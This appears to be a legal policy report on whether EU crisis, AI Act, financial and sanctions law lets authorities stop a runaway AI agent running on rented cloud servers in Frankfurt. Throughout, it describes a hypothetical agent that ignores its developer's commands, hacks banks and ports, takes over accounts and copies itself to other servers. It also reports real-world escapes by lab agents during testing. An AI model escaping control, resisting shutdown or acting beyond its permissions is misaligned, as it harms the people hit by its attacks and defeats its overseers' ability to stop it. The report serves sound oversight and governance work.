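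IMERA has three modes. The default is contingency mode, in which the Commission and the member states watch for early warnings and run simulations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU law tackling supply chain shocks enters into force* (2026). Each member state has a central liaison office that must report significant incidents to the Commission and the other states without undue delay. Ireland's is in its Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, according to *Safeguarding Supply Chains with Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2026), an article by the Irish business group Ibec. If the agent disrupted Irish ports, this office would have to report the disruption, but IMERA gives the office no power to instruct the Dublin provider.

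The Council can activate vigilance mode when a threat could grow into an internal market emergency within six months. National authorities then monitor the supply chains of goods and services that the Council has listed as critically important. They can send companies questions, but the companies don't have to answer. The stronger measures require emergency mode.

Companies can also prepare for emergency mode by writing voluntary crisis protocols under Article 10. Any company can take part, whereas the DSA's protocols are mainly for large platforms. Cloud providers could use one to agree when they would suspend a dangerous workload and whom they would call. Such a protocol would be the closest thing to a planned stop under IMERA, but it would not bind companies that hadn't joined, and it would apply only after the Council activated emergency mode.

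### When a runaway AI would count as a crisis

Article 3(1) defines a crisis as a sudden, unexpected and exceptional event of extraordinary nature and scale. The event must have, or be able to have, a severe negative impact on the functioning of the internal market. It must also disrupt free movement or supply chains. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459*, required only the extraordinary event. An AI disaster that left trade and travel unaffected would not meet the narrower final definition.

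Recital 7 mentions large-scale cyberattacks alongside forest fires and earthquakes, so an agent that does its damage by hacking could cause a crisis. One break-in at a Spanish bank would be far too small to count. If the agent disabled the booking systems of ports and haulage firms in several countries, and lorries could no longer deliver, the disruption would probably meet the definition.

Loss of control alone is not enough. An agent that nobody can stop but has not yet disrupted anything might justify vigilance mode, which would improve information about supply chains but leave the agent running.

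Article 2 excludes several sectors from IMERA:

- medicines, medical devices and certain other medical supplies
- semiconductors
- energy products and electricity
- financial services
- defence products

The Council therefore couldn't list payment services as crisis-relevant even if the agent had paralysed the banks, and the Commission couldn't use IMERA to ration the data center's electricity. Cloud computing and data-center space are not excluded. Finished servers are probably covered too, because the semiconductor exclusion applies only to the chips themselves.

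### How the Council activates emergency mode

The Commission proposes emergency mode after considering the opinion of the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board, which consists of representatives of the member states and the Commission. The Council then decides. IMERA doesn't specify a voting rule, so Moberg (2025) concludes in *Internal Market Emergency* that a qualified majority is enough, as it is for the Chips Act's crisis stage.

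An emergency under Article 17 requires concrete and reliable evidence that the crisis has created obstacles to free movement that affect at least one sector of vital social functions or economic activities. If supply chains are disrupted, the Commission and the Council must also assess whether substitutes are available. The indicators they must consider include the number of reported incidents, the number of people who rely on the disrupted sector, and whether companies have failed to solve the problem voluntarily within a reasonable time. If the Dublin provider could close the developer's account itself, that last indicator would count against an emergency.

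The Council can activate emergency mode without activating vigilance mode first. Emergency mode can last up to six months, and the Council can extend it by up to six months at a time. As under the Chips Act, there is no deadline for the proposal or the vote, so the procedure would probably take days at best.

Besides activation, the Commission needs the Council to adopt a list of crisis-relevant goods or services before it can use its strongest tools. These are goods or services that are essential for responding to the crisis and hard to replace or do without. The Commission must then adopt a separate implementing act for each binding measure, identifying the listed goods or services it covers. It can use an urgent procedure for information requests, but not for requests to prioritize certain goods.

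The Council of the EU appears to have activated neither vigilance mode nor emergency mode by 5 December 2026. According to Paulic's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*, the Board was due to hold its first formal meeting on 4 June and to discuss, among other topics, how the situation in the Middle East was affecting supply chains. Ibec had already described an energy crisis caused by the war there, but IMERA does not cover energy products. The Council's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026), a summary of the internal market ministers' meeting on 3 December, lists debates on industrial policy, public procurement and better regulation, but none on IMERA. This is weak evidence, because the Council could have activated a mode at another meeting. However, activation requires a formal Council act, which is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

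### What the Commission can do in an emergency

| Tool | Can it cover cloud services? | Can the recipient refuse? | Possible result in the Frankfurt case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 27) | Yes, if the Council has listed them | Yes, with reasons | The provider reports on shortages |
| Faster product approval (Article 28) | No, only goods | It gives companies a quicker route and orders them to do nothing | New servers reach the market sooner |
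| Priority-rated request (Article 29) | No, only goods | Yes, without reasons | A manufacturer delivers servers to hospitals first |
| Recommendations on distribution and supply (Articles 34 and 35) | Yes, if the Council has listed them | Yes, because they are advice to member states | Germany helps providers add capacity |
| Buying for or with member states (Articles 36 to 39) | Yes, if the Council has listed them | Yes, by not offering to sell | The Commission rents computing for hospitals |

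**Information requests** are possible only during a severe shortage of a crisis-relevant good or service, or when one is imminent. The Commission first invites companies to answer voluntarily. If it still lacks the information it needs, it can send each company an individual decision. The company can then either give the information or explain why it can't, so these later requests are compulsory only in a limited sense, although Houthoff's *Q&A Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, describes them as compulsory. A company can also refuse if preparing the answer might significantly disrupt its operations, and IMERA sets no fine for ignoring the request.

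The company can be given up to 20 working days to reply and can ask for one extension. Even an immediate answer would be of little use against the agent, because for services the Commission can ask only about disruptions and shortages in the supply chain. It could ask the Dublin provider whether it was running out of capacity, but not which customer was running the agent or on which machines.

In a **priority-rated request**, the Commission asks a company to make or deliver certain goods before others. The Commission can send one only if there is a severe and persistent shortage that its other tools cannot solve, and it must tell the company that it may refuse. A company that accepts gets a fair price and is not liable to other customers for contracts it has to break as a result. If it then fails to deliver, deliberately or through gross negligence, the Commission can fine it up to €100,000,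 or €25,000 if it is a small or medium-sized company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its findings.

The Commission could ask a server manufacturer to put hospitals first, but it couldn't even ask the Dublin provider to do so, because cloud computing is a service. The protection from customers' claims, like the one in the Chips Act, would not cover a cloud provider that was afraid to stop the agent.

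The Commission's original proposal would have let it instruct companies to prioritise certain orders without their consent (Somssich, 2025, *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*). After sharp criticism, lawmakers required the companies' consent, so an IMERA request is much weaker than the priority-rated orders that the Commission can give some chipmakers. Even the original proposal would only have let the Commission force companies to supply, not to stop services.

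Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission can recommend that member states share crisis-relevant goods or services with states that lack them, or increase supply by speeding up permits and helping companies expand. For cloud computing, this could mean faster approval for new data centers. Member states don't have to follow these recommendations.

**Buying services** gives the Commission influence as a customer. It could rent computing capacity for hospitals in several states from a willing provider. The provider would decide which machines to offer, and the Commission could not take over servers already rented to the agent's developer.

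Somssich finds that IMERA seems suited to the problems of the pandemic, but asks whether it is flexible enough for other kinds of crisis. Moberg reports that Somssich fears lawmakers focused too much on COVID-19, which would make IMERA less useful as a general crisis law. A runaway AI system illustrates the problem, because IMERA's tools can increase the supply of a service but cannot reduce it.

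### When a shutdown is itself the emergency

IMERA defines a crisis but not an "internal market emergency", although the Council has to decide whether one exists. Moberg, who teaches EU law at the University of Gothenburg, derives a definition from Article 3. He defines it as a sudden and extraordinary event that has a significant negative impact on the internal market and severely disrupts free movement. A severe disruption of supply chains can also be enough if member states have responded with their own measures or are likely to.

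On this reading, the emergency primarily harms the market and only secondarily the people who live in the member states. Moberg therefore distinguishes an "emergency in the EU", such as a pandemic, from an "EU emergency", which threatens the market. Governments often cause the second by closing borders or banning exports in response to the first.

Moberg's example is the 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull. The ash endangered aircraft, but he thinks the restrictions that grounded planes would probably have been the reason to activate emergency mode, if it had existed then.

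The same could happen with a runaway AI system. Suppose the agent has spread through several cloud regions, and Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands order the providers to shut them down. The agent stops, but hospitals, ports and haulage firms across the EU lose their systems. The shutdowns have created a second emergency, this one EU-wide, and the Council could respond by activating emergency mode and listing cloud computing as a crisis-relevant service. The aim would then be to get the servers running again, which would be dangerous if nobody had removed the agent from them.

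Moberg warns that a government and the Council could apply different emergency rules to the same events. EU law would take precedence, even over a state of emergency under a national constitution. He also cautions against exaggerating the risk of abuse, because a qualified majority of governments would have to vote to limit their own powers, and IMERA grants less far-reaching emergency powers than national constitutions can.

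His definition allows for emergencies that no government caused. He suggests an event like the 2021 grounding of the container ship Ever Given, which blocked the Suez Canal for six days. An AI system that crippled logistics software would be similar, because goods could stop moving before any government intervened.

### Could Article 21 block a shutdown in Frankfurt?

Suppose the Council has activated emergency mode and listed cloud computing as a crisis-relevant service. The Dublin provider hesitates to act against the agent, and Germany decides to give it an order under German law. Article 21 forbids member states to introduce certain measures when they respond to the emergency. Four of them could matter here:

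- measures without a time limit
- bans on exporting crisis-relevant services to other member states, or measures with an equivalent effect
- restrictions on cross-border services that disrupt the supply chains of crisis-relevant goods and services, or that cause or worsen a shortage of them
- discrimination between companies based on where they have their registered office, central administration or principal place of business

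The third prohibition is the most serious obstacle to closing the region. A provider based in Ireland uses servers in Germany to supply customers in Spain and Poland, so an order to switch them off restricts a cross-border service. If the region has 10,000 servers and the agent uses 50 of them, closing it takes the other 9,950 away from other customers. That could easily cause a shortage of a service that the Council has just declared essential. Powering down the whole hall would be worse, since its other tenants would lose their servers too.

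Germany would struggle to defend the closure as justified. The E-Commerce Directive lets a state restrict a foreign online service for reasons of public security, but Article 21 of IMERA contains no such exception. Recital 43 describes the forbidden measures as manifestly disproportionate and says they should be judged against IMERA's own rules, not against the EU treaties or other EU law. A court that followed the recital would decide only whether the closure was on the list of forbidden measures, without weighing the danger of the agent against the harm of the closure.

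An order to suspend only the agent's workload is much safer. It would free 50 servers for other customers, reducing any shortage of cloud computing. The Spanish bank and the Polish logistics firm would lose access to the agent, but an AI agent is a different service from the cloud it runs on, and the Council would probably not have listed AI agents. If the Council had listed them, perhaps because hospitals relied on them for scheduling, Germany would have to show that losing this one caused no shortage.

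The ban on export restrictions shouldn't prevent such an order either. When applying a similar rule in the EU treaties, the Court of Justice has treated a national measure as equivalent to an export restriction if it affects exports more than domestic trade (Gysbrechts, C-205/07, 2008). An order to suspend one account for all users, including those in Germany, would not normally have that effect. Germany would also need to give the order an end date, for example 72 hours later, and avoid treating the provider more harshly because it is based in Dublin.

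An Irish order would face similar limits. If Ireland told the provider to keep serving Irish customers but cut off everyone else, the order would be very close to an export ban. The limits might apply even to an instruction under NIS2, since a national authority would issue it. Article 2(4) protects other EU laws that contain specific rules on crisis response. It doesn't name NIS2, but the laws it names are only examples, so the provider and the authority could both make a reasonable case about whether NIS2 is protected.

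### Is Germany responding to the emergency?

Article 21 applies "during an internal market emergency mode and when responding to an internal market emergency". Moberg leans towards reading these as two separate conditions that must both be met, though he isn't certain lawmakers intended this. On that reading, Germany could argue that it was responding to a crime or a danger on its own territory, and that the order had nothing to do with the internal market.

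Moberg points out that this argument would make Article 21 ineffective, because almost any government could describe its measures as a response to a national problem, as many could have done during the pandemic. He considers this outcome not very likely, and a court would have good reason to avoid it, since it would defeat the purpose of the law.

The cause of the emergency should matter. If the Council had activated emergency mode because the agent was disrupting Europe's ports, stopping the agent would obviously be a response to that emergency. If the Council had activated it because an earthquake had destroyed several data centers, and the agent happened to escape the same week, Germany's argument would be much stronger.

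Article 21 might not cover an order issued before emergency mode begins, because it forbids states to "introduce" the listed measures during that mode. Germany would probably issue its order on the first night, days before the Council could vote to activate the mode. The order would still have to comply with the ordinary rules, including the E-Commerce Directive, and recital 39 makes clear that IMERA doesn't relax those rules outside emergency mode. If the order counted as a response to the emergency, Article 20 would require Germany, once the mode was active, to lift it as soon as it was no longer justified. Renewing an expired order might count as introducing a new one.

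Article 20 also requires a state to inform everyone affected before a restriction takes effect. It sets no minimum notice period, so short notice to the provider and its customers might be enough for an urgent order. Closing a region would require telling far more people.

### The national-security clause

Germany's best defence of a wider shutdown is Article 2(6), under which IMERA does not affect the member states' responsibility for national security or their power to protect essential state functions, including maintaining law and order. An agent attacking hospitals, water systems and the police would threaten all of these. If Article 2(6) applied, Article 21 would not prevent Germany from closing the region.

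The history of the clause gives this argument some support. The 2022 proposal, as reproduced by EU Monitor, already protected national security, but lawmakers later added a sentence saying that it remains the sole responsibility of each member state. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Single market emergency instrument*, an account of their 2024 agreement, also reports that crisis measures should not affect national security. The added sentence may have changed little, though, because it repeats a rule already in the EU treaties.

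The argument against a broad reading is that Article 21 would then forbid almost nothing, because a government that closes a border or bans an export in a crisis can usually claim to be maintaining order. The Court of Justice has also held that a state cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. A court would therefore probably want evidence that the agent threatened the state or public safety, and that the order was meant to address that threat. Germany would struggle to provide this evidence if the agent was only manipulating share prices.

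The court would probably also ask why Germany hadn't chosen a smaller measure. If the provider could still suspend the developer's account, security concerns would justify ordering that suspension but would hardly justify closing the region. Germany's position would be far stronger if the agent had taken over the provider's management software and was restarting itself on other customers' machines, because closing the region might then be the only way to stop it.

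IMERA sets no penalty for a state that violates Article 21. The Commission could take Germany to the Court of Justice, but a judgment would normally take many months. The provider or one of its customers could act faster by asking a German court to suspend the order, because national courts must enforce EU regulations. The order would remain in force until a court suspended it, so a German official could close the region immediately but might have to defend the decision in court the next day.

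## Can the AI Office take a model offline, and does that bind its host?

The European Commission can require a developer to take an AI model off the EU market, and since 2 August 2026 it can fine one that refuses. It has this power under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which it enforces through its AI Office. Loss of control of an AI system can itself be a reason to act under the AI Act, whereas under NIS2 and the crisis laws it matters only if it leads to something else, such as a cyber incident or a disruption of trade. But the order binds the company that provides the model, not a cloud provider that only rents out servers. In the Frankfurt case, the order would go to a developer that can no longer stop its agent.

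### When loss of control counts

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3, can perform many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or the agent in the Frankfurt case.

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), a model has systemic risk if it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it. The Act presumes a model has reached that level if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, keep them secure and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the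 risks providers must address. The AI Act could therefore cover an agent that only spread false rumours, which NIS2 would not.

The risk must exist "at Union level", and the definition includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public safety or security that can spread at scale. One break-in at a Spanish bank might be too small to qualify, but if customers in several member states use the same model, it is good evidence that the same could happen elsewhere.

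Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A report could prompt an investigation, but the Commission can also open one without a report. That matters because the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, although OpenAI had filed no formal report on it.

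The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models.

### From a question to a recall

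The Commission can first request documents and information under Article 91. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to judge compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can trigger an evaluation.

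The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model: the weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it. The demand goes to the developer, who must arrange the access, and the access must serve the evaluation. This power gives the Commission no right to shut down the servers in Frankfurt.

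The power to take a model offline is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which allows the Commission to request that a provider do any of the following:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

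The first power doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties most relevant to a runaway agent, so the Commission would need the second or third. The second requires an evaluation. The third requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", which is a condition of all three. It would be odd if a recall, which is harsher, needed less evidence than a request to reduce a risk. A court would probably expect the Commission to show either a breach or a substantial danger, and to explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

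Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93, so compliance is not voluntary, despite the word "request". The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine providers for giving misleading answers and for refusing access to a model.

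Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the model's provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. Such commitments could help prepare the model's host for an emergency. For example, the provider could commit to giving the host a tested shutdown procedure and written permission to use it. The commitment would bind only the provider, but the host would have less reason to hesitate in an emergency.

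### How fast the Commission can act

The dialogue is optional, and a recall doesn't formally require an evaluation. The main delay is the provider's right to be heard. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the recital that gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation. Providers normally get at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear them afterwards. The Commission could therefore send a request within a day or so if it already had the evidence.

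Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation appears to offer a faster route. It allows the Commission to order interim measures against a model provider, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the provider has infringed the Act.

This route is legally less secure. The regulation cites as its basis two provisions of the AI Act on the arrangements for evaluations and fines, so a provider could argue that Article 5(3) of the regulation goes beyond the Act and is invalid. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the Act already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only sets the procedure. An urgent request under Article 93 would be safer, because ignoring one is expressly punishable.

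A fine takes much longer. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

### The national route

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe and lawful, enforce the Act against many AI systems. The AI Office enforces it when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, and when the system is built into one of the largest platforms or search engines designated under the DSA. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Omnibus gives the Office sole authority over these systems. In the Frankfurt case, Germany's authority would have to leave the agent to the AI Office if the developer trained its own model, but would be in charge if the developer built the agent on another company's model.

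That authority would use the procedure in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the relevant operator to correct the problem, withdraw the system or recall it. The authority can set the deadline, which can't exceed 15 working days. If the operator doesn't act, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system involves a prohibited practice. The measures stay in place during that period.

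The evaluation has no deadline, so the authority could finish it in a day if the facts were clear. Finding a breach would be harder. When the authority reports its measures, it has to indicate whether the system involved a prohibited practice, failed the high-risk requirements, followed a flawed standard or broke the transparency rules. Hacking a bank doesn't obviously fit any of these, and the high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027. The authority might have to rely on an incidental breach, such as the agent emailing the bank's staff without disclosing that it was an AI.

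### Is a cloud provider an "operator"?

Article 79 binds "operators", which include providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Article 93 binds only providers of general-purpose models. Whether either article binds a cloud provider depends on what it sells.

| Role | Definition in short | A cloud provider that only rents out servers | A cloud provider that also sells the model |
|---|---|---|---|
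| Provider | Develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | No | Only for its own models, or products it markets as its own |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority | No, its customer does | Only when it uses a system itself |
| Importer | Is based in the EU and first places a non-EU company's system on the EU market | No | Possibly |
| Distributor | Otherwise makes an AI system available on the EU market | No, it supplies computing | Probably, if it sells a complete system |

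The Dublin provider in the Frankfurt case only rents servers to the developer, so it holds none of these roles. A distributor has to make the AI system itself available, and here the developer offers the agent to the bank. An authority could argue that the host is part of the supply chain because the agent could not reach its customers without the servers, but by that reasoning the electricity company might be a distributor too.

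A cloud provider that sells a model through its own service, as Amazon does with Anthropic's models on Bedrock, comes closer to being covered by the Act. It would still not normally be the model's provider, because another company developed the model and markets it under its own name. The definitions of importer and distributor cover AI systems but not models on their own, so a cloud provider that sells only API access to a model could fall outside both roles. One that sells a ready-made agent would probably fall within at least one of them. An authority could order that seller to stop offering the agent, but the order would not extend to every server it rents out.

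A cloud provider can also become the provider of a modified model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The legal position is much simpler when the developer and the host belong to the same group. Google, for example, develops Gemini and owns a cloud business. If a Gemini agent escaped on Google's own servers, an Article 93 request would go to a group that could stop it there. But different subsidiaries provide the model and run the servers, and the Commission might still have to deal with that.

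The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes an amended Article 25, which requires a company that supplies services used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what technical access and assistance it will give. This could cover cloud services, but it would affect hosts only indirectly, through a contract rather than a public order.

The Market Surveillance Regulation, which also applies to AI systems, comes closer to binding the host. If nothing else would remove a serious risk, an authority can order the removal of content about a product from a website or app. If that order is ignored, the authority can require online service providers to restrict access to the site or app. A cloud provider that hosts the developer's customer website might receive such an order. Like a court-ordered restriction under the DSA, this would cut off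 customers but not the agent.

### Models that were never released, and models that anyone can copy

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that a company uses only internally is therefore largely outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The recitals suggest an exception if the internal use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. An AI that writes the code for a company's public chatbot might fall under this exception.

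This exclusion is central to the dispute over the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during testing and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the exclusion puts testing beyond the Act. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

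The Commission has a reasonable argument if the developer has released the model or later does so. Article 55 requires the provider to address systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The argument is much weaker for a model that is never released. The Commission's strongest power, ordering a model's withdrawal from the market, would also be of little use because the model was never on the market.

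Openly released weights create the opposite problem. The model is on the market, and the Act applies in full if it has systemic risk, but anyone may have downloaded a copy. The Commission could require the developer to stop distributing the model and warn its users. It could not make the developer delete copies on servers the developer doesn't control, and a fine for failing to do so would be hard to justify because Article 101 requires intent or negligence. National authorities could act against companies that build or use AI systems with the copies, but they would have to find each company separately. The same limits would apply if an agent had copied its own weights to servers outside its developer's control.

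### An order to the developer in the Frankfurt case

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The developer does this by selling access to a Spanish bank and a Polish logistics firm, provided the model is its own.

A withdrawal would stop new sales. A recall goes further, because the Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Yet the developer could comply by locking out the bank and the logistics firm while leaving the agent running without customers. To prevent that, the Commission would have to specify, either in the recall or in a request to reduce the risk, that the developer must end the agent's processes. A request to reduce the risk would be clearer, but it would require an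 evaluation first.

The agent ignores the developer's commands, but the developer may still be able to shut it down as a customer of the Dublin cloud provider. If it controls its account, it can delete the virtual machines or ask the provider to close the account. A customer that requests a shutdown can hardly claim compensation for it afterwards, so the provider would face much less risk in complying. The US order of June 2026 similarly led Amazon to cut off two models at Anthropic's request.

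This fails if the agent has taken over the account, rented servers under another name or moved into other customers' machines. The developer then has nothing useful to ask for, and the Commission has no power under the AI Act to instruct the Dublin provider or the operator of the hall.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. On 11 September, after questions about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

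The AI Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. It asked, among other things, whether the companies' models run in environments the models cannot escape. In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

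Stanciuc reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. There is no sign that the Commission has used Article 93 against anyone. It spent four months asking about incidents that were already over, which doesn't show how fast it would act against an agent that was still running. Its capacity is limited, though, with about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

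### Proposals for a European response

Most of the published proposals would enforce or supplement the existing rules. In an open letter to EU leaders, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing use and test results instead of relying on self-declarations. Better information about computing use could help an authority find the right servers, but the authority would still need the legal power to stop them.

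The letter also supports an international proposal, Canada's Technology Stability Board for AI. The EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for slowing the pace of the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Some members of the European Parliament want to add liability rules to the AI Act. If those rules covered hosts as well as developers, they could make cloud providers more willing to stop a dangerous customer. But as Uuk describes them, none of these proposals would let an authority order a host to suspend a workload.

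## Can a provider be stopped through its customers, suppliers or assets?

The AI Act gives the Commission power over a model's developer but not over a company that only rents out servers. Other EU laws can put pressure on a compute provider through the companies it deals with. Financial supervisors can make banks stop using a critical cloud provider. A proposed cybersecurity law would let the Commission ban certain suppliers' equipment. The Council can also impose sanctions that forbid anyone in the EU to do business with a named person or company.

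Of these, only sanctions could end the agent's workload in the Frankfurt case. They would bind the Dublin provider and the data-hall operator directly, whichever country supervises them. But all 27 governments would have to agree, the Council would need a person or organization to list, and the existing sanctions rules target hostile actors rather than accidents.

| Route | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Effect in the Frankfurt case |
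|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers (Digital Operational Resilience Act) | A critical technology provider leaves a risk to financial companies unaddressed | Financial supervisors | Months | Banks leave the provider, and the agent keeps running |
| Suppliers (Cybersecurity Act 2, a proposal) | A foreign state could exploit its influence over a supplier | The Commission, after a vote by member states' representatives | Weeks at best | The provider replaces some equipment |
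| Assets and dealings (sanctions) | Conduct described in a sanctions law | The Council, unanimously | Days if governments agree, otherwise months | The provider must stop renting servers to a sanctioned developer |

### Making banks leave a cloud provider

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA; Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) has governed how banks, insurers and other financial companies manage their technology. It allows three EU-level financial regulators to jointly name technology providers as critical and supervise them directly (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025).

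The regulators published their list of critical technology providers on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with the registers in which financial companies record their technology contracts. The 19 companies include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The law firm PwC Legal also lists IBM, Deutsche Telekom and two data-center operators, Equinix and InterXion, which both have large sites in Frankfurt. The list also includes Oracle and SAP, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

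Supervisors can make banks leave one of these providers only at the end of a long procedure in Article 42:

1. One of the three regulators, called the Lead Overseer, examines the provider and sends it recommendations, for example on security or subcontracting.
2. The provider has 60 calendar days to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't follow them, according to Springlex's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022). If it does neither, the Lead Overseer must disclose this publicly.
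3. Supervisors inform the banks of the risks. If a bank does too little about them, its supervisor warns it that a decision may follow within 60 days.
4. As a last resort, the supervisor can require banks to suspend their use of the service, "either in part or completely", until the provider has dealt with the risks. Advisera's *Article 42* reproduces this power. If necessary, the supervisor can also make the banks end their contracts.

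Article 42 has no urgent version of this procedure. The supervisor must give the banks time to move to another provider, because switching suddenly could disrupt payments.

The final decision binds the banks, so the provider can keep its servers on. Suppose the Frankfurt region has 10,000 servers, of which banks rent 1,500 and the agent uses 50. A complete suspension would empty the banks' servers, but the agent's 50 would keep running because its developer is not a financial company. The provider could then offer the 1,500 free servers to its remaining customers, including the developer.

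Article 42 also doesn't cover the Spanish bank's use of the agent, because the bank buys it from a developer that is not on the list. The bank's supervisor could instead use its general power to end conduct that breaches DORA, for instance if the bank had never assessed the agent's risks. The bank would then have to stop using the agent, but the agent itself would not be shut down.

The result would be different if the bank ran the agent itself, on cloud servers in its own name. To stop using those servers, the bank would have to shut down its virtual machines, which would also shut down the agent. A supervisor could therefore use DORA to stop a bank's own runaway agent, unless the agent had copied itself elsewhere.

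DORA may be more useful for preparation. If a runaway agent could disrupt banks that share its cloud, the Lead Overseer could recommend that the provider maintain a tested procedure for isolating a dangerous customer. The Lead Overseer can fine a provider for refusing information or inspections, but not for rejecting a recommendation. A large cloud company would still have a strong commercial reason to accept one, because it could eventually lose its banking customers if it refused. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, each designated provider must also name a legal entity as its contact point, which would help officials reach the company quickly.

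### Banning a supplier's equipment

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act, known as Cybersecurity Act 2, alongside its amendments to NIS2. The proposal covers the same kinds of organisations as NIS2, including cloud providers, data centers and banks. It addresses "non-technical risks" in their supply chains, chiefly the risk that a foreign government could use its influence over a supplier to spy or cause disruption. Losing control of an AI agent is a technical failure, so it would not normally be a reason to use the proposal's powers.

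The Commission could ban categories of organisations from using high-risk suppliers' components in "key ICT assets", the parts of their systems that it considers essential and sensitive. It could also prohibit them from transferring data outside the EU or having it processed remotely from there, and restrict outsourcing of their operations.

According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), the highest fine, up to 7% of annual turnover, would apply to breaches of the ban on components. The maximum for breaking the limits on data transfers or outsourcing would be 2%. A cloud group with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €7 billion for breaking the component ban, but only up to €2 billion for breaking the other limits.

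The ordinary procedure is slow. A group of national cybersecurity officials would have six months to assess the risks. The Commission would then have to identify the key assets, list the suppliers and allow time to replace their products.

The proposal contains two faster routes. If the Commission saw a significant cyber threat to the EU's security in a supply chain, it could assess the risks itself under Article 99(3), after consulting the member states. Under Article 103(6) and (7), it could ban components from one foreign company in exceptional circumstances, if they posed a significant non-technical risk to at least three member states. The company would have a right to be heard, with an allowance for urgent cases.

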